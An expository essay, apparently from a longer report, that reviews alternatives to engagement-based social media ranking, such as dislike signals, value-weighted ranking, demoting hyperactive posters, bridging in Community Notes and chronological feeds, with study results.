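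Making feedback more convenient can also increase participation. One platform raised it as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. Facebook put a small X in the corner of every post. Clicking it removes the post and records a dislike. Facebook then trained a model to predict dislikes and used the predictions in ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3% on Facebook's survey measure, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8% to 10% less common.

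These results show that a rarely used button can improve everyone's feed, but not whether the people who press it get what they want. Someone who presses Meta's "Show Less" button may expect never to see a topic again, but according to Social Media Today, the button only lowers a reel's ranking score temporarily.

Negative buttons are also easy to abuse, because a group can report or dismiss an opponent's posts to bury them. Platforms limit the damage by capping the weight of these signals. Some have also explored trust scores for users, so that suspicious complaints could go to a human reviewer instead of straight to the ranker.

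In 2026 Instagram and Facebook added controls that let people choose topics or describe in plain language what they want to see. Stray had predicted such controls two years earlier, giving the example of telling TikTok to show fewer videos about trains. With a written description, people can ask for things that no fixed menu covers. But participants in the 2024 workshop warned that people who rarely press a button may be even less willing to write a sentence.

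### Ranking by personal values

Users could instead state their general values once and let the system apply them to every post. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X using Schwartz's 19 values. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user's weights determine how much each value raises or lowers the post's rank.

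Suppose posts are labelled from 0 to 6 for caring and for dominance, and a user gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −0.5. A post about neighbours helping after a flood, labelled 5 for caring and 0 for dominance, scores 5. A boast about crushing a rival, labelled 0 for caring and 6 for dominance, scores −3. Neither score depends on how likely the user is to reply.

The researchers tested the system in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they measured people's values with a questionnaire. In the second, people set the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw their own feed in two orders, one based on their values and one on engagement, and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, though less reliably once they had combined several values. The two orders were almost uncorrelated. Across 188 feeds, the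 average Kendall's tau was 0.06, which means about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

People can recognise a feed without preferring it or being better off after months of using it. Ranking by stated preference may also show people more of what they already agree with, as the earlier Twitter audit suggested. A platform or government could use the same weights to impose its own values on everyone, a risk that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

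Another difficulty is that people disagree about which values a post expresses. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people label the values in 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement between people was low overall, and an off-the-shelf language model agreed with them even less.

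A model that adapted to each person after a few sample ratings did much better. Its labels correlated with that person's own labels about 66% more strongly than other people's labels did. The system can therefore use one person's idea of humility. But that person has to label some posts first, and most users do not even open their settings.

### Giving less weight to extreme users

A few very active users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, so a ranker could reduce their influence without asking anyone about values. Researchers tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports the results. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds:

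- an engagement feed, designed to resemble those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which demoted people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

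This is good evidence that a feed can be less toxic without being less enjoyable. But the diversified feed combined three changes, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from demoting the most active users. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the feeds hardly changed what participants posted, liked or shared. A commercial version would need safeguards to avoid demoting people who post often for good reason, such as a local reporter covering a flood.

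### Bridging

Bridging favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. X uses it for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers write and rate. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes:

| Note | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval among all 100 | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 77% | 50% |
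| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A simple vote would rank note A first because the left has more raters, while bridging would rank note B first. Community Notes implements bridging without asking raters about their politics. It uses matrix factorisation to place raters and notes along the line that best explains the raters' disagreements, then scores each note by the approval that this line does not explain.

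Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that the notes this method favoured were rated more helpful and did more to correct false beliefs. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. The Facebook finding is only a correlation, and it might weaken if a platform ranked its whole feed this way, because authors would start writing for mixed approval.

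An organised group could also manipulate the ranking by voting in ways that make its members appear to belong to the other side. A more basic objection is that agreement is not the same as truth. An accurate report that embarrasses one party may get little approval from that party's supporters, and bridging would then rank it below something bland. The method suits notes, which are meant to persuade sceptical readers, better than investigative journalism.

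### Feeds without ranking

A chronological feed needs no ranking target, but people use it less. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that experiments consistently find substantially higher long-run retention with engagement ranking. In the 2020 election study (Guess et al., 2023), switching to a chronological feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

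In the 2020 study, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was also higher in the chronological feeds, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Switching off a ranker removes its quality penalties along with its predictions of engagement, and Facebook's temporary measures against false claims of election fraud may have widened the gap between the feeds. But on Bluesky, the chronological feed was less toxic than the engagement feed. The effect of removing a ranker therefore depends on what it did besides predicting engagement.

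Australia's government plans to require chronological feeds by default, so people would have to opt in to algorithmic ones. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies object because users say they prefer feeds without algorithms but then engage less with those feeds. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling is bad for companies that sell advertising but may be good for everyone else. The companies' figures cannot settle this, because time spent does not measure whether users found a visit worthwhile.

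Changing the default would probably have a large effect, because many Australians would presumably keep whichever feed they were given. Only between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users opted out of its algorithmic feed in 2022. Existing users would still see posts from accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow, so the first months would be a poor test of how chronological feeds affect people who start with them.
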